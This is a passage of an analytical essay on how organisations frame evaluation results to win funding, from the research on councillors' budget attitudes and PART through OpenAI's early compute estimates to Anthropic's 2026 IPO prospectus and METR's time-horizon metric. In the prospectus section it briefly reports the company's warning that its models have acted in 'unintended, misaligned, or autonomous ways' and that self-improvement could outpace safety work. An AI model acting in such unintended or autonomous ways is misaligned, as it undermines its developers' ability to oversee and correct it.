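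A weakness of these experiments is that nobody spends any money. Budget records cover real money, but lobbying, party politics and last year's budget also influence funding, so researchers have to separate their effects from the effect of the score.

### One rating, several budgets

In 2002 the administration of President George W. Bush introduced the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART) to base budgets on results. PART gave federal programmes a score out of 100 and a label such as "effective" or "ineffective". Moynihan (2006), in *What Do We Talk About When We Talk About Performance*, had graduate students assess PART evaluations to see whether a rating determines how much money a programme should get. Students who examined the same programme reached different, logically defensible conclusions about its performance and how much money it needed.

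A programme that keeps doing well may have earned a larger budget, or it may already have enough. A weak programme may deserve to close, or it may be weak because it is short of money. Each conclusion relies on an assumption that isn't in the rating, usually about what caused the result. An organisation that argues for growth whether its ratings are good or bad picks whichever assumption leads to a larger budget, so each request can look reasonable on its own.

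Moynihan's test was exploratory, and its participants were students, who don't answer to voters. It clearly showed that people can reach opposite conclusions, but not which conclusion working politicians prefer.

### Danish and Flemish councillors

Nielsen and Baekgaard (2015), in *Performance Information, Blame Avoidance, and Politicians' Attitudes to Spending and Reform*, ran a randomised survey experiment with 844 Danish city councillors. They told councillors in the treatment group whether the schools in their own municipality were performing above, around or below the national average, and gave the control group no such information. The performance information was true, and Nielsen (2013), in *Performance Information in Politics and Public Management*, explains that it took account of social and economic differences between places.

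The survey then asked all the councillors whether they wanted less, the same or more spending in each of 11 policy areas, and reminded them that an increase in one would leave less for the others. The researchers were interested only in the answer about schools. To measure attitudes to reform, the survey described a plan to close one of two schools and teach everyone in the other, which would save 4–8% of their budget. Councillors rated their agreement with the plan from 0 to 10.

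Councillors who learned that their schools were doing either badly or well wanted to spend more than councillors from similar municipalities who had learned nothing. Those who learned that their schools were average wanted to spend less. Only good news had a clear effect on councillors' views about reform, making them less willing to merge the schools.

Nielsen attributes the response to low scores to politicians' wish to avoid blame. Schools are popular and voters notice when they fail, so a politician who cuts a failing school's budget risks blame, while one who adds money is at least seen to act. High scores give politicians a chance to claim credit. The drop after average scores is harder to explain. Nielsen suggests that councillors who want to give more to both the best and the worst schools have to take the money from those in the middle.

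Of the experiments, this one comes closest to supporting both halves of the two-way argument. It doesn't show that publishing scores increases total spending, because the effect was the opposite in municipalities with average scores. But if the pattern is real, an organisation with middling results has a reason to describe them as either excellent or alarming. A good score also brought some protection from interference, which may matter as much to a head teacher as a larger budget.

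*Rational planning and politicians' attitudes to spending and reform* repeated the experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Of the 5,462 councillors contacted in 225 municipalities, 1,484 (27%) took part. Comparable exam grades were not available, so the treatment group learned how their municipality ranked on educational capacity, the extent to which local children could attend a primary school without leaving the municipality.

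| Score shown | Spending, Denmark | Spending, Flanders | Reform, Denmark | Reform, Flanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | More | More (weak evidence) | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Average | Less | More (weak evidence) | No clear effect | Less willing (weak evidence) |
| High | More | No clear effect | Less willing | Less willing (weak evidence) |

Low scores raised support for spending in Flanders, as they had in Denmark, and high scores again reduced support for reform. But high scores did not raise support for spending in Flanders, and the effect of average scores was the opposite of the one in Denmark.

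Even the two effects that passed the researchers' statistical threshold rest on weak evidence. The researchers estimated a coefficient of 0.32 for the effect of a low score on spending, which means the low score raised the odds of a more generous answer by about 38% (e^0.32 ≈ 1.38). If half the councillors would otherwise have asked for more money, about 58% would do so after seeing the low score. But if the score had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The estimated effect of a high score on reform was a drop of 0.4 points on the 11-point scale, and chance alone would produce an effect that large about 7% of the time. The researchers ran six such tests and accepted anything below 10%. If the tests were independent, that gives a nearly even chance of at least one false alarm. The researchers had predicted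 both effects in advance, which makes them more credible.

Across all the Flemish councillors, seeing a score made no clear difference to how much they wanted to spend. It did make them less willing to merge schools, which was the only main result that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

The Flemish and Danish results may differ partly because the Flemish scores measured school capacity and the Danish ones measured exam performance. The obvious remedy for a shortage of school places costs money, and a municipality with plenty of places has little reason to pay for more. A high exam average, however, doesn't imply that schools have all the money they need. One might therefore expect low scores to have had a stronger effect in the Flemish case than in the Danish one, so it is a little surprising that the effect was so weak.

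Councillors were also more willing to spend on schools, whatever the score, in the 92 municipalities whose strategic plan already included expanding municipal education. The researchers couldn't assign plans at random, so those municipalities may differ from the rest in other ways.

Later researchers have overstated how well the replication went, even with no budget at stake. Lindermüller, Sohn and Hirsch (2021) write in *Negative media reporting and its effects on performance information use* that it reproduced the positive effects of high and low scores on spending and the negative effect of average scores. The summary table in the Flemish replication shows that only the effect of low scores matched the Danish study.

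### Bad press and party politics

Lindermüller and colleagues also ran an experiment to test whether fear of blame explains why funders support weak services. They recruited 74 master's students who worked for the German federal government and had an average of eight years' experience in the public sector. Each student advised an imaginary town on funding its two hospitals. Both hospitals had improved on their average for the past three years, but Hospital B had improved more in patient satisfaction and in the number of patients treated. Half the students also read press quotations criticising public hospitals in general.

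Students rated how much each hospital should receive on a scale from 1 (much less than in previous years) to 7 (much more). Without the negative press quotations, they slightly favoured the stronger hospital, rating it 3.95 and the weaker one 3.65. With the quotations, the weaker hospital's rating rose to 4.16, while the stronger one's stayed about the same at 3.97. The software also recorded how long students looked at each hospital's figures. The quotations raised the average time spent on the weaker hospital from about 21 seconds to 29 and made almost no difference for the stronger one.

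The students' answers fit the theory of blame avoidance and suggest that a bad score attracts money mainly when somebody outside is complaining. But the effect is small. All four averages are close to 4, the midpoint of the scale, so even the most favoured hospital received little more than it had before.

Demaj, in *What Can Performance Information Do to Legislators?*, also tried to account for politicians' convictions. The subjects were 57 members of Swiss state parliaments and 65 students, who were asked about the budget for road building, which the Swiss right tends to favour and the left to oppose. The legislators read a performance report stating that traffic jams exceeded the official target and would reach three times the target by the following year. It added that the current budget could not pay for the new roads needed to meet the target. Some legislators then saw a government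 proposal to raise the roads budget, and others saw one to leave it unchanged. The students saw neither a report nor a proposal. Everyone then chose a change to the budget, from −100% to +100%.

| What subjects saw | Who they were | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| No report, no proposal | Students | 11% |
| Report, proposal to keep the budget unchanged | Legislators | 24% |
| Report, proposal to increase the budget | Legislators | 34% |

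Demaj concludes that performance information makes people move further from the existing budget. The first row can't support this, because the people who saw no report were students who had never sat in a parliament and were about 28 years younger on average than the legislators who saw one. Legislators may be more willing than students to change a budget even without a report.

The averages also ignore direction. If one legislator cuts the roads budget by 30% and another raises it by 30%, the average size of change is 30%, even though the two changes cancel out. Left-wing subjects mostly chose cuts and right-wing subjects mostly chose increases, so a report of worsening traffic did not make everyone want to spend more on roads.

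The comparison between the two proposals is sounder, since only legislators saw them, and all of these legislators had the same evidence. Right-wing legislators changed the budget by 20% on average when the government proposed no change, and by 42% when it proposed an increase. Left-wing legislators changed it by 28% or 29% under either proposal. These figures are rough, because there were only about 14 legislators for each combination of proposal and trade-off. Still, they suggest that the amount an organisation requests can matter as much as its findings, at least to people who already agree with it.

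### When only the wording changes

The councillors in Denmark and Flanders responded to different scores. Testing whether phrasing matters by itself requires keeping the results the same and changing only the description. Isabelle Boutron and colleagues did this in a 2014 randomised trial in medicine. They studied spin, their term for wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify.

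Researchers collected published abstracts that presented a new cancer treatment favourably even though it had not done significantly better on the trial's main outcome. They then rewrote the abstracts without this spin. One group of 150 clinicians each read an abstract with spin, and another 150 each read one without it. Each clinician rated the treatment's benefit on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who read the spin rated it 0.71 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

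So wording alone can change expert readers' opinions, though perhaps not by much, since the confidence interval almost reaches zero. The clinicians who read the spin also rated the trial as less rigorous, by about 0.6 points, and were more interested in reading the full article. Some of them seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still thought better of the treatment.

The trial is the cleanest evidence here that reframing a finding changes what readers believe, but it is not direct evidence about budgets. The clinicians judged a treatment from one page, whereas a budget committee can usually question the people who made the claim.

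### Ratings and the president's proposed budgets

Between a score and an actual budget come several more decisions, and PART makes some of them visible. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, ran the scheme. Its examiners worked through a list of yes/no questions with each programme's officials. The score for a section was the percentage of "yes" answers, and the total weighted the four sections as follows:

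Total = 0.2 × purpose and design + 0.1 × planning + 0.2 × management + 0.5 × results

A programme with perfect marks for purpose, planning and management but only 20% for results would score 60, close to the average of 63. OMB labelled programmes "results not demonstrated" if they lacked adequate measures of what they achieved. In the first year, 51% of the 234 programmes received this label.

By the time of the president's budget proposals for fiscal year 2005, OMB had rated another 176 programmes. *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB* (Gilmour and Lewis, 2005) compared the scores with those proposals, excluding programmes whose budgets would change by more than 100% and controlling for each programme's type and political background. A score ten points higher was associated with a proposed budget change four to five percentage points more favourable.

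That could mean only that the administration gave high scores and large budgets to programmes it liked. Gilmour and Lewis therefore also looked at programmes that OMB had scored in both years. They reasoned that a programme's politics should hardly change in a year, so if its budget rises along with its score, the score is probably part of the reason. Ten extra points were again associated with four to five percentage points. This check is not conclusive. OMB officials told them that programmes had requested most of the re-evaluations, and managers who expect a better score are probably more likely to request one.

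A programme's proposed budget was more closely related to its score for purpose than to its score for results, although results made up half the total score. Among the newly rated programmes, ten more points for purpose was associated with almost six percentage points more money, while the score for results made no detectable difference. The purpose questions asked whether a programme addressed a real need and whether it duplicated other work. An examiner's politics could easily affect the answers, and a programme can score well on these questions without achieving anything. Gilmour and Lewis think OMB relied on these answers because so many programmes had no good measure of results.

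Among the programmes that OMB rated first, the link between score and funding also depended on programme size. For programmes with budgets under $75 million, a score ten points higher went with about 13 percentage points more funding. For those above $500 million, the difference was under one percentage point and could easily have been chance. Large programmes have powerful supporters, so a poor rating gives OMB little leverage over them. The newly rated programmes did not show the same clear advantage for small ones.

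Some individual cases look closely like Moynihan's classroom. Compensation for military veterans scored 15 out of 100, and the president proposed 16% more money for it. A scheme that helped states pay for jailing illegal immigrants also scored 15, and he proposed to abolish it. The national programme for testing schoolchildren scored 94 and was due for no increase.

### What Congress did with the ratings

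The president proposes a budget, but Congress decides how much to appropriate. *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?* (Heinrich 2011) examined the evidence that 95 Department of Health and Human Services programmes sent to OMB. Most of it was qualitative and came from inside the programmes, and about half the programmes did not compare themselves with similar ones elsewhere. Programmes that offered no numbers, baselines or independent evaluations received lower scores, so OMB seems to have cared about the quality of the evidence. But the scores had no discernible effect on the programmes' funding over time.

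Frisco and Stalebrink (2008), whom Demaj cites, also found no significant effect of the scores on congressional appropriations. Heinrich describes a study of 973 programmes by Norcross and Adamson (2008), which found that the president tended to propose more money for programmes with good ratings and less for those with bad ones. Congress's funding decisions showed the same pattern, but more weakly. The study used simple cross-tabulations, so it can't separate the effect of a rating from everything else that distinguishes a popular programme.

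One reason for the gap is that OMB both gave the scores and drafted the budget proposals. An examiner who thought a programme pointless could give it a low score for purpose and also recommend a smaller budget, so the two would match even if neither had caused the other. Members of Congress had no part in the scoring, and some suspected that PART was a cover for the administration's own preferences. According to Gilmour and Lewis, a long-serving member of the appropriations staff admitted at a hearing that he didn't know what PART was.

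Opposite reactions can also cancel out. Suppose that 20 programmes receive low ratings, and that Congress rescues ten of them with 8% more money and punishes the other ten with 8% less. The ratings have changed all 20 budgets, but the average change is zero, so a study that looks for a general tendency will find no effect. The Swiss legislators and the two programmes that scored 15 are reasons to take this possibility seriously. Heinrich's result counts against the idea that Congress systematically rewarded good scores, but it can't rule out that members used the scores in arguments on both sides.

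Answering a survey is also simpler than setting a budget. The Danish councillors each gave a personal view about schools. To turn such views into funding, they would have to win over their party, bargain with colleagues who want money for roads or nursing homes, and start from last year's figure. A modest shift in attitudes could disappear during that process, and nobody studied what the Danish or Flemish councillors did at their next budget meeting.

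### How well the two-way argument works

An organisation that wants to grow whatever its evaluation finds needs funders to respond generously to both good and bad results.

The evidence that bad results bring in money comes from elected politicians and a service that voters care about. The evidence is reasonably good for Danish schools and weak for Flemish ones. The German students became more generous to the weaker hospital only after reading hostile press coverage. In the PART records, by contrast, low scores went with smaller proposed budgets on average. An obscure federal grant scheme with poor results has no equivalent of parents who would protest, so the White House could propose to abolish it without much fear of blame.

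Good results increased support for spending in Denmark but had no clear effect on spending in Flanders. In Washington, they led the president to propose larger budgets, but Congress did not reliably follow those proposals.

Only the Danish experiment found more support for spending after both good and bad news. Moynihan's students showed that almost any organisation can use either good or bad results to argue for more money, but these studies don't suggest that the argument usually succeeds. It seems most likely to succeed when a public service is popular and the public is anxious. The evidence that a good score protects an organisation from reform is stronger, since the effect appeared in both Denmark and Flanders, though only weakly in Flanders.

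### The people who write the reports

Nearly all of these subjects were funders, or stood in for funders, reading about somebody else's work. They did not draft the request, nor did they choose what to test, which the organisation does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. The experiments can therefore explain why reframing a finding might bring in more funding, but they cannot show how often organisations do it.

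*Broadcasting good news and learning from bad news* comes closer to showing how the organisations being evaluated use their results, with a survey experiment on 514 managers of Danish public schools. Some managers read a version in which their performance figures were improving, and others read one in which the figures were declining. Those with declining figures were more inclined to use them inside the school, for learning and control, while those with improving figures were more inclined to use them outside it, to account for their work and build support.

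If managers behave as they said they would, they mostly keep poor results inside their organisations instead of using them to argue for more money, even though Danish councillors might have provided it. They may fear for their own reputations, or they may not know how forgiving politicians would be. Funders would then see a flattering selection of unaltered figures.

An exploratory part of the same study looked at managers who doubted the quality of the performance measure. These managers used the figures in the same way inside the school whether the figures rose or fell, but they were still willing to show improving figures to outsiders.

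## AI capability findings as a case for capital

The Danish managers whose figures were improving used them to build support for their schools. AI developers use their results to raise far more money, often from investors and suppliers. A supplier that owns shares in a developer and sells it computing power has less reason than a budget committee to doubt that the developer needs more.

### What a computer game showed about compute

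OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Elon Musk as its co-chair. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, told Musk that researchers couldn't yet build AI because they lacked key ideas. He wrote that big computer clusters are worth having but "play a less important role".

By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind. His colleagues were training a program to play Dota 2, a competitive video game, and found that it played better when they added computers. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with Musk, Sutskever reported that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He wanted ten times as many GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, within two months.

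The Dota evidence covered only one-against-one play, a small part of the full game, which has teams of five. By 12 July the program had beaten OpenAI's best test player, but opponents could still exploit it "by playing weirdly".

That day Sutskever sent Musk and another founder, Greg Brockman, a plan for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he saw "reason to believe AGI can ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

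The Dota results support the first request well. The second figure is more than 800 times the first, and Sutskever didn't say how fast spending would grow. If it starts at $12 million and is g times larger each year, the total after n years is

$12 million × (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

Spending would pass $10 billion in the tenth year if it doubled annually, the seventh if it tripled, and the fourth if it grew tenfold. No Dota experiment could show which rate was right or when the spending could stop.

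Sutskever acknowledged the biggest limitation, writing, "We're still missing several key ideas." He expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware, much as physicists would work out the universe if they had a big enough particle accelerator. That was a reasonable bet given the history of the field, but it went well beyond anything his team had measured.

### From a compute estimate to a for-profit company

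Brockman met Musk the next day to discuss merging with a chip start-up, and they ended up talking about OpenAI's legal structure. By Brockman's account, both thought a non-profit might no longer be the right form. On 21 July Musk forwarded a news story about China's AI plans and suggested it was another reason to change course. This argument relied on comparison with a rival and had nothing to do with Dota. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018 and, later, a government project.

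On 11 August the program beat the world's best players one against one. Musk wrote that night, "This is the triggering event."

Six weeks of negotiation over shares and board seats followed. Musk wanted most of the equity and to be chief executive, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control". On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman told him they feared he could end up with absolute control over AGI, and he broke off the talks.

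The case for a company under a particular person's control rested on several claims, some much better supported than others.

| Claim | Evidence the founders had |
|---|---|
| More compute makes a better Dota player. | Their own experiments |
| AGI will need billions of dollars of hardware. | An extrapolation that assumed researchers would find the missing ideas |
| Donors will not give that much. | Disappointing experience with donors, and later conversations in which people were keener to invest than to give |
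| A for-profit company should own the work. | An inference from the fundraising problem, with other options still open |
| Musk, or somebody else, should control it. | Nothing in the research results |

The founders considered several other ways to pay for the same computers, including much larger donations and a sale of digital tokens. Musk proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, which would have supplied a billion-dollar budget immediately. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a capped-profit company governed by the non-profit.

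OpenAI also needed less money at first than the $10 billion figure suggests. In private notes from November 2017, reproduced in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that it would need at most $150 million for 2018. He added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". The notes count against the idea that the Dota results had made the change in structure urgent, although a laboratory that expects to need billions later has good reason to settle its structure early.

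OpenAI's 2024 timeline presents the need for compute with more certainty than the emails below it. According to the timeline, research progress in "early 2017" led the founders to realise that they would need billions of dollars of compute to build AGI. The earliest 2017 email on the page dates from June, and the July message gives $10 billion as an upper limit and includes the caveat that key ideas were missing. The timeline omits both qualifiers, but they appear in the emails further down the page.

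### Two readings of the same notes

In his lawsuit, Musk accepts that the founders worried about raising enough money through donations. He argues that he wanted any new entity to serve the non-profit's mission, and that the others secretly planned a for-profit. His lawyers quoted private notes in which Brockman wrote that if the founders committed to the non-profit and turned it into a company three months later, "then it was a lie".

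OpenAI responded with longer extracts. Musk's filing had quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain an "essentially philanthropic" endeavour, but in the full notes of the call he asks how to turn the non-profit into a philanthropic *company*. OpenAI also says that Brockman and Sutskever never made the commitment that would have become a lie, and that Brockman was explaining in his notes why they shouldn't make it.

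Both parties chose their extracts to win a case, so neither selection is a neutral history. They agree on the premise most relevant here, that AGI would probably cost more than donors would give, but disagree about promises and control. A court can rule on whether the founders kept their word to Musk without deciding whether $10 billion was a sound estimate, and no ruling could make a Dota result evidence about who should own AGI.

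### Whether the estimate held up

Sutskever was right that compute would matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that growth in compute has driven much of AI progress so far, and reports that the largest developers now plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars.

His total looks much too low. Anthropic, a rival developer, recorded $7.3 billion of compute and infrastructure spending in 2025 and almost $9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, which comes to over $16 billion in eighteen months at one company. The comparison is rough because some of that money was spent on serving customers, and people still disagree about whether any existing system counts as AGI.

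His dated predictions were less accurate. He thought that within three years robotics should be "completely solved", AI should prove a long-standing theorem and win programming competitions consistently, and chatbots should be convincing. By July 2020 the chatbots were arguably close, but the rest were not. He also promised that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) by the end of August 2017, but researchers are still working on them.

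The same message contained a very good bet on compute and several bad forecasts, all stated with similar confidence. Nobody reading it in 2017 could have used the Dota results to tell which was which. The low total is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI inflated the cost to justify becoming a company. A founder might instead understate the cost to make the goal seem affordable, but nothing in the emails suggests that Sutskever did this.

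### Anthropic's case to investors

In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made its own public case for compute. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. It released the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), on 26 October.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its code in September 2026. From July to September, the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic doesn't say how much of the code goes into use without human edits, or define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that several of its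 operating metrics have no third-party verification.

An amended version added a dollar measure. Anthropic valued its own use of Claude at the prices it charges customers, and found that this value had exceeded its monthly staff costs, excluding share-based pay, since April 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* also reports that the value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. These figures show that staff use Claude heavily, but they are a poor guide to what staff gain from it, because doubling Anthropic's prices would double the value without the engineers getting any more done.

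Anthropic ties these figures to compute through what it calls "closing the loop", in which each version of Claude helps to build the next by running experiments, preparing training data and checking code. It told investors, "we believe the compute we devote to internal usage compounds these gains", and said that this strengthens its lead. The code counts support the claim that Claude does a lot of the work. Compounding is a stronger claim, because it requires each round of improvement to make the next one faster or cheaper. Anthropic fairly presents compounding as a belief, but it is hard to check.

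The company's other argument for compute is that customers want more than it can supply. In a September draft, it said future demand would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". The sales figures are strong evidence that customers want the product. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

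Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. All of these uses share one pool of compute, so the shortage Anthropic's customers face depends partly on how much the company keeps for research. The argument for the research share is that more research will keep producing models people pay for. Anthropic's record supports that expectation, since earlier research produced the models now in demand, but it doesn't show how much more compute would be worth buying.

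In a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the blogger thezvi describes self-improvement as the core of the business plan and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to rivals without it. Anthropic's estimate of its market has even weaker support. Mint reports that the company effectively suggested a $40 trillion opportunity, based on the value of the work that "knowledge workers" did worldwide in 2025. Counts of code contributions are little evidence of how much of that work Claude could do, or what employers would pay for it.

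### Why the compute totals differ

Press estimates of Anthropic's compute deals range from around $450 billion, for cloud agreements alone, to more than $900 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted its own total in the October filing. Reporters therefore had to add up individual deals, and their estimates differ partly because they included different ones.

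IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026) lists the main cloud contracts: $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon, $44.9 billion with Microsoft and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX. A *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi also includes up to $86 billion with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. These total about $476 billion, a little more than the *Journal*'s figure of around $450 billion for cloud agreements.

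Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives a total of roughly $637 billion because it also counts Broadcom, from which Anthropic leases equipment. Anthropic has also reserved capacity for 2028 to 2031, which UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts at $125–150 billion, and has a deal worth over $20 billion with the chipmaker AMD. Adding $150 billion for the reserved capacity and $20 billion for AMD to the $637 billion gives $807 billion, which matches MarketWatch's estimate and is close to the "roughly $800 billion" in other reports.

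| Total | What it appears to include |
|---|---|
| About $476 billion | Named cloud contracts |
| About $637 billion | Cloud contracts and Broadcom leases |
| About $807 billion | Cloud contracts, Broadcom leases, reserved capacity and AMD |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase commitments and leases in a later version of the filing, mostly for compute |

The last figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, which reports a further $150–175 billion of arrangements without fixed amounts.

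Anthropic could avoid some of this spending. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, based on the September draft, reported that about 80% of the $518 billion then planned was non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic used the capacity. The largest exception was a set of agreements with Musk's AI company, then worth up to $84.5 billion, most of which Anthropic could cancel with 90 days' notice. Investors will overestimate the risk if they treat the "$800 billion of commitments" as debt, or the opportunity if they treat it as confirmed demand.

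Anthropic had also committed to most of this capacity before it could have known the September code figures, so those figures can't have been the reason for those commitments, although earlier internal results may have been. The September figures can still help justify the commitments to investors.

### What legal liability changes

A prospectus is more cautious than a launch announcement because under American law investors can sue a company over a materially false or misleading statement in its prospectus. Anthropic therefore has good reason to count its code contributions correctly and to write "we believe" before a claim about compounding.

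The IPO filing also has to describe what could go wrong. Mint counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages, beginning with a warning that Anthropic's models have already behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) found about 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business in the September draft.

One of these warnings applies directly to the compounding claim. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* quotes the company as saying that using AI to speed up its research may cause its models to advance faster than its safety work. Including this warning suggests that the company did not want only to impress investors.

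Length is a poor measure of candour, though, since companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. thezvi thinks that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it mentioned existential risk only briefly. The threat of liability also deters some false claims better than others. A court could compare the 90% figure with Anthropic's records, but nobody could easily prove that a company didn't believe in its own growth.

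### The offering

Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above the $70–78 range it had given investors. It sold most of the 980 million shares, and existing shareholders sold the rest. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* puts Anthropic's own proceeds at about $79.4 billion.

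The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, valuing the company at around $2 trillion, and closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That was a strong result on a day when American share indexes reached seven-month lows.

It doesn't show that investors accepted the self-improvement argument. They could also see that Anthropic's revenue had grown 14-fold in a year and that it had made an operating profit in the second quarter. Before the listing, some investors cut their valuation from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after the company disclosed financial details at an event. That suggests they were paying close attention to the accounts.

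Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private placement involving Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, sell it compute, resell Claude and compete with it. A supplier that invests may earn back part of its investment through chip or cloud sales even if the research produces less than Anthropic hopes. Its investment is therefore weaker evidence for the capability claims than one from an investor that sells nothing to Anthropic.

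### When a laboratory measures its own automation

The prospectus figures are part of a wider effort by AI developers to measure how much of their own research AI can do. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

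If a model that judges who led each project tends to give AI too much credit, it will repeat that error across thousands of projects. Human researchers could check a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. Even perfectly accurate ratings would measure the share of work that Claude leads, not how fast the company makes progress.

Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and that AI makes this half 45 times faster. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up as

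1 / (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the share of the work that gets faster and k is how much faster it gets. With s = 0.5 and k = 45, the answer is 1.96. Infinitely fast coding would raise it only to 2, because the other half of the work would take as long as before. If coding took 80% of researchers' time, the answer would be about 4.6. Anthropic's 45-fold increase is in the volume of code, and engineers may write far more code than they need when it costs them little effort, so the real gain could easily be smaller than either result.

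This may help explain why Anthropic could report that Claude writes nearly all its code and still find no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. The second finding is the better test of compounding because it concerns the pace of research. It doesn't rule out a smaller acceleration, or a larger one later.

OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September, when it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. That is consistent with calling the system an intern, but the system is still some way from running a laboratory on its own.

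The best independent check is a small study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Two papers can't establish a success rate, and newer models may do better. Still, the study separates engineering, which is mostly what Anthropic's code figures count, from judging what to do and whether it worked, which the agents did not manage.

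### The same figures in two arguments

Anthropic had used its code figures before, for a different purpose. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Tom's Hardware covered it as a warning that Claude was building itself faster than expected. By October a closely related measure had passed 90%, and Anthropic used it in the prospectus to help show investors why the company was pulling ahead.

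Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay between the two called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and called for slower development. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes his view that an extra year or two of safety work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

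The two arguments are compatible because rapid improvement can make a technology both profitable and dangerous, as Anthropic says in its prospectus. If the measurements are sound, a government may have reason to slow every developer down while an investor has reason to buy shares. Both arguments are weaker if the measurements exaggerate the acceleration, so the company's critics should be careful not to believe the figures in one setting and dismiss them in the other.

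The two requests are in tension, however, because Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down while Anthropic asked investors for money to keep its lead. On the day of the listing, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and said the new money strengthened its resolve. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

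The compute contracts make that promise more expensive to keep. Anthropic must pay much of the cost whether or not it uses the capacity. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will average $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the revenue Anthropic was earning in mid-2026. If the company paused training to investigate a safety problem, it could use some of the computers to serve paying customers, but it would still owe Google and Amazon for the rest.

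## Outside evaluators' results in other people's arguments

Anthropic was selling shares when it wrote its own prospectus, whereas METR sells neither shares nor AI models. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. People often cite one of its graphs when they argue about how fast AI is improving. Thompson (2026), in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, calls METR's analysis "load-bearing" for people who predict that AI is about to take off. Most of those people had no part in the tests.

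### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

METR starts by timing people on its tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the online publication Transformer, Witkin counts 170 tasks in the original set. Of these, 66 take a person between one and 30 seconds, 97 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours. When several people complete a task, METR uses the geometric mean of their times. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR has no timed human attempt at most of the longer tasks, so their times are estimates.

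The model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

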